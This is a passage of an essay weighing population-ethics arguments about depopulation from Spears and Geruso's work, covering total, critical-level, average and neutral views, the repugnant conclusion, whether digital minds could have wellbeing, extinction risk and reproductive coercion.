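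The table applies these views to a fall from 10 billion people to 2 billion, assuming that machines keep each remaining person's life as good as it would have been.

| View | Loss if each life scores 10 | Loss if each life scores 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | 240 billion |
| Critical level of 5 | 40 billion | 200 billion |
| Average of people alive at the time | None | None |
| Neutral about adding happy people | None | None |

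As lives get better, the loss from a smaller population grows by a larger proportion on a critical-level view than on the total view. With a higher critical level, better lives can turn a gain into a loss. If the critical level were 15, the fall in population would be a gain of 40 billion when each life scores 10 and a loss of 120 billion when each scores 30.

The average view gives a different answer if the average covers everyone who has ever lived. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears (2023) estimate that there have been about 120 billion births so far, and that fewer than 30 billion will follow if the world's birth rate settles at the US level. Suppose past lives scored 2 on average and future lives score 30. With 30 billion more births, the all-time average would be 7.6. A stable population of 10 billion would add 120 billion births in about a thousand years, bringing the average to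 16. So even a supporter of the average view could regret depopulation in a rich future, because each additional life would be much better than most past lives.

On other views, an extra person matters less the larger the population already is. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson tested two leading versions using plausible assumptions about how many people live across history and how well. Both gave almost the same answers as the total view.

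The neutral view is the main obstacle for Spears. Someone who holds it can reject his most important argument whatever AI does, on the grounds that nobody is deprived of anything by never existing. The book challenges this view with a thought experiment in which readers imagine that half the people they know and love had never existed. They wouldn't miss those people, but they are surely right to be glad of them. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that by the same reasoning he ought to be sad not to have twice as many friends. That reply seems fair, since people value their friends partly because they know them, and the thought experiment relies on that attachment.

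Broome has a stronger argument against neutrality. He compares a world without a certain child, Ann, with one in which she has a good life and one in which she has a wonderful life, and assumes she makes no difference to anyone else. If adding Ann leaves the world exactly as good as before, then both worlds with Ann are as good as the world without her, and so as good as each other. But the wonderful life is better for Ann and worse for nobody, so the two worlds with Ann can't be equally good.

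A defender of neutrality can avoid the contradiction by replying that the worlds with and without Ann are impossible to rank, rather than equally good. But if adding people makes outcomes impossible to rank, it can also prevent gains and losses for everyone else from making an outcome better or worse overall. A stable population might then not count as better than a shrinking one, even if it made existing people somewhat richer.

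Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it's bad to create miserable ones. The forum reader who objected to the thought experiment about friends also pointed out that doubling the population would double the number of people who have depression or live in war zones. The total view already subtracts their suffering, but someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness could welcome depopulation. That position would be harder to hold if AI helped cure depression.

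Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears suggest getting around such disagreements by checking whether a policy has support from a range of ethical views. Every view in the table favours stabilization as long as other people's ideas and demand improve each person's life. If AI took over those contributions, the neutral view and the view that averages over people alive at the time would no longer support it. AI could therefore reduce the number of people Spears can persuade without weakening his main argument.

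### The repugnant conclusion

Derek Parfit raised the best-known objection to the total view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". On the scale used here, 10 billion people scoring 30 total 300 billion points, while 400 billion people scoring 1 total 400 billion. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and many philosophers treat it as a reason to reject the total view.

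Spears has spent much of his career in population ethics arguing that philosophers should not reject a view because it implies the repugnant conclusion. In *Why the repugnant conclusion is inescapable*, Spears and Budolfson (2018) argue that all the leading views imply something worse, the very repugnant conclusion, in which enough lives barely worth living can outweigh both the loss of excellent lives and the addition of many terrible ones. These views include the average view, which most philosophers had thought avoided the problem.

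In *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021), Spears and Budolfson trace the mistake to definitions that leave out people whom the choice does not affect. Suppose 10 billion people in the past had miserable lives, each scoring −10. Adding 1 billion people who score 30 raises the average to about −6.4, while adding 20 billion who score 1 raises it to about −2.7. The average view therefore favours the 20 billion lives that are barely worth living. Since no view escapes every such case, they conclude that avoiding the repugnant conclusion should not be a core goal of population ethics.

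Spears also co-wrote *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues), a joint statement by 29 authors. They argue that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. This weakens a popular objection to the total view but gives no positive reason to accept that view, and not all of the authors accept it.

The repugnant conclusion is also very different from the choice about depopulation. It requires a trade-off between the number of people and the quality of their lives, but Geruso and Spears expect a larger population to be better off on average as well as in total. If machines produced all the ideas, a larger population might no longer raise the average, but the additional people in a rich automated world would still have lives far better than barely worth living.

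### Whether AI could enjoy anything

Spears allows one exception to his argument. If you stipulate that AI will be good at enjoying things "in a morally relevant way", he told Moorhouse, "then great". Geruso and Spears also mention the hope that humanity will "pass the baton of wellbeing" to artificial intelligences. They write that depopulation might then be no big deal, but ask whether the reader is sure.

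In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why digital minds could get much more wellbeing out of the same resources than people can. If a mind can run on a computer, its owner could copy it in minutes, run it faster than a human brain and perhaps design it to feel more pleasure. It might also need far fewer resources than a person. In the earlier example, 24 billion digital minds scoring 10 each would supply the missing 240 billion points, and their number would depend on computers instead of birth rates.

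But Spears may have conceded more than he needed to. On the total view, a world with 10 billion people and these digital minds is still 240 billion points better than one with 2 billion people and the same digital minds. He insists on this comparison when people tell him that robots will make a small population rich enough. With digital minds, the loss from having fewer people would be a smaller share of all the good in the world, but it would be just as large.

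The exception would be if people and digital minds competed for energy or land. A smaller human population could then leave room for more digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing more efficiently than people do. The total view might favour that exchange, which some people see as a reason to doubt the view.

Nobody knows whether an AI system could enjoy anything. Some philosophers think that the right kind of information processing would be enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on. Others think that consciousness depends on being alive, or on some other feature of biological brains. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there was a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future, and that companies should prepare for it. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic started a research programme on the welfare of its models and let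 some of them end abusive conversations. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued the same year that there was no evidence that existing systems were conscious and that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic still treated their moral status as an open question.

Evidence about whether language models have experiences is hard to interpret because they learn from human writing and can describe joy fluently whether or not they feel any. Their success at mathematics or programming is also weak evidence, since a system might do both without experiencing anything. A mind that can enjoy life can presumably suffer too, so billions of copies working without rest could greatly reduce total wellbeing.

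In 2023, Geruso and Spears asked whether anyone should be confident that minds outside human bodies would be doing the "living and feeling" within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers spiralled downwards. AI has since advanced so quickly that a shortage of scientists now looks much less likely to be an obstacle. But the progress has been in what AI can do, and machines could surpass people at every kind of work without ever enjoying anything.

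Several readers in the forum debate thought that AI would make depopulation matter much less. Most meant that AI would take over innovation or keep the economy growing, which doesn't address the argument about good lives. A few suggested that AI might itself count as population. That is relevant to the argument, but it depends on whether AI could be conscious, which nobody knows.

### Small populations and extinction

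*With a Whimper* was a draft chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Geruso and Spears set population ethics aside and argue that depopulation threatens that future in other ways.

Geruso and Spears begin with a diagram in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which represents future people with stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. MacAskill would ideally have drawn five million figures, for a world of ten billion people that lasts 500 million years. Geruso and Spears calculate that at the US birth rate there would be only three. Annual births would fall below 10 million in 2445, a level last seen around 800 BCE. They worry that humanity could become small enough for some other disaster to wipe it out, though they don't expect the decline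 itself to continue until the last couple has one child.

One of their examples is an asteroid that will kill everyone unless somebody pays to deflect it. Deflecting it costs the same however many people there are. If incomes per person are equal, a 0.1% tax on 10 billion people raises twice as much as a 50% tax on 10 million.

AI could change this result, because an automated economy's output doesn't have to depend on how many people own it. Ten million people, each a thousand times richer, could raise the same amount of money with the same 0.1% tax. At a birth rate of 1.6, the population would also take about 900 years to fall from 10 billion to 10 million, which leaves a lot of time for technology and birth rates to change.

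However, money would not help with every threat. A disease that killed all but one person in a thousand would leave 10 million survivors from a population of 10 billion, but only 10,000 from a population of 10 million.

An economist who worked on the research for the book suggested in the forum debate that more people might also bring some dangers closer. Suppose that after a fixed amount of human effort, humanity will invent something that destroys it. A larger population would then reach the disaster sooner, and the same number of people would have lived in total. If AI does most of the research, the date of the disaster would depend much less on population. Geruso and Spears leave out threats that become more or less likely as the population changes, so their chapter does not settle whether a larger population is safer overall.

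### Growth, choice and coercion

In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a critical review of the book, Dave Karpf says its chapter on good lives argues for longtermism while avoiding the word. This is only partly right, since someone could value additional good lives in the next century without making the distant future a priority. He argues more convincingly that the arguments for stabilization would equally support massive population growth. On the total view, 20 billion good lives are better than 10 billion, and robots that made it cheap to support more people would remove one of the usual reasons to limit population growth.

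Spears and Geruso can reply that they are only comparing stabilization with depopulation. That reply is consistent, but a reader who finds unlimited growth absurd has a reason to question the premise that leads to it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who admires the book, is less worried about growth. He writes in *Review (#2/2) of After the Spike* that a recovery in birth rates need not stop at replacement, and that humanity could rebound to whatever size it wants.

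Karpf also thinks future generations could choose larger families. He imagines the year 2175, with about 4.1 billion people and much empty housing, and finds it plausible that people would respond by having slightly more children. He argues that low birth rates today, unlike carbon emissions, do not rule out a later recovery. Chappell partly agrees, but laments the lives that would be missing in the meantime. On the total view, those missing lives are a loss even if the population later recovers, and the loss is greater if AI has made lives very good.

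Karpf thinks the proper alternative to promoting births is to leave people's reproductive choices alone. Spears and Geruso do not want to force anyone to have children either. Life & Letters (2025), a University of Texas publication, noted that they do not demand massive families. Spears told Moorhouse that a person who has no children may be making no mistake, even if society is making one by not doing more to support people who want them. The book compares having a child to donating a kidney, which can do a great deal of good but is not obligatory.

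Geruso and Spears oppose coercion partly because it fails. They write that governments have done terrible harm by forcing people to have children or preventing them from doing so, without much evidence of lasting changes in birth rates. Texas restricted access to reproductive health care, and Spears says its birth rate in 2023 was still lower than in any year before COVID. This objection would be weak on its own, because some future policy might work, but the kidney comparison gives a reason against coercion that would apply even then.

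Politicians might ignore that reason. When Geruso and Spears showed their ideas to a colleague in public health, she warned them that supporters of coercion would use arguments like theirs as cover and cite depopulation to justify another round of repression. They wrote that her concern came "from a place of wisdom".
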